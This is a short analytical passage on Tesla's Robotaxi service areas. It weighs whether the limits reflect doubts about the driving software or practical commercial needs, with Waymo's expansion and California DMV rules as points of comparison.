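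Robotaxi's geographic limits suggest that Tesla isn't yet ready to rely on its software alone everywhere it sells the supervised version. They also make it hard to argue that restricting a Tesla by location is impractical. Outside the Robotaxi areas, drivers have to correct the software's mistakes, and the Autopilot crashes are a good reason to doubt that they always will.

Tesla's plan to expand supports another reading, that the limits are temporary and mostly commercial. A taxi company needs places to charge, clean and repair its cars, so it would probably start in a few cities even with perfect software. Waymo also began with small areas and enlarged them.

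Tesla's operations within Austin would be better evidence of why it limits the service than the size of the service area is. If its driverless cars use the same roads in the same weather as owners do with the supervised system, the limits are probably commercial. If Tesla suspends the service in fog or routes its cars around difficult junctions, the software is more likely the reason. To offer driverless rides in California, Tesla would have to declare such conditions to the DMV.
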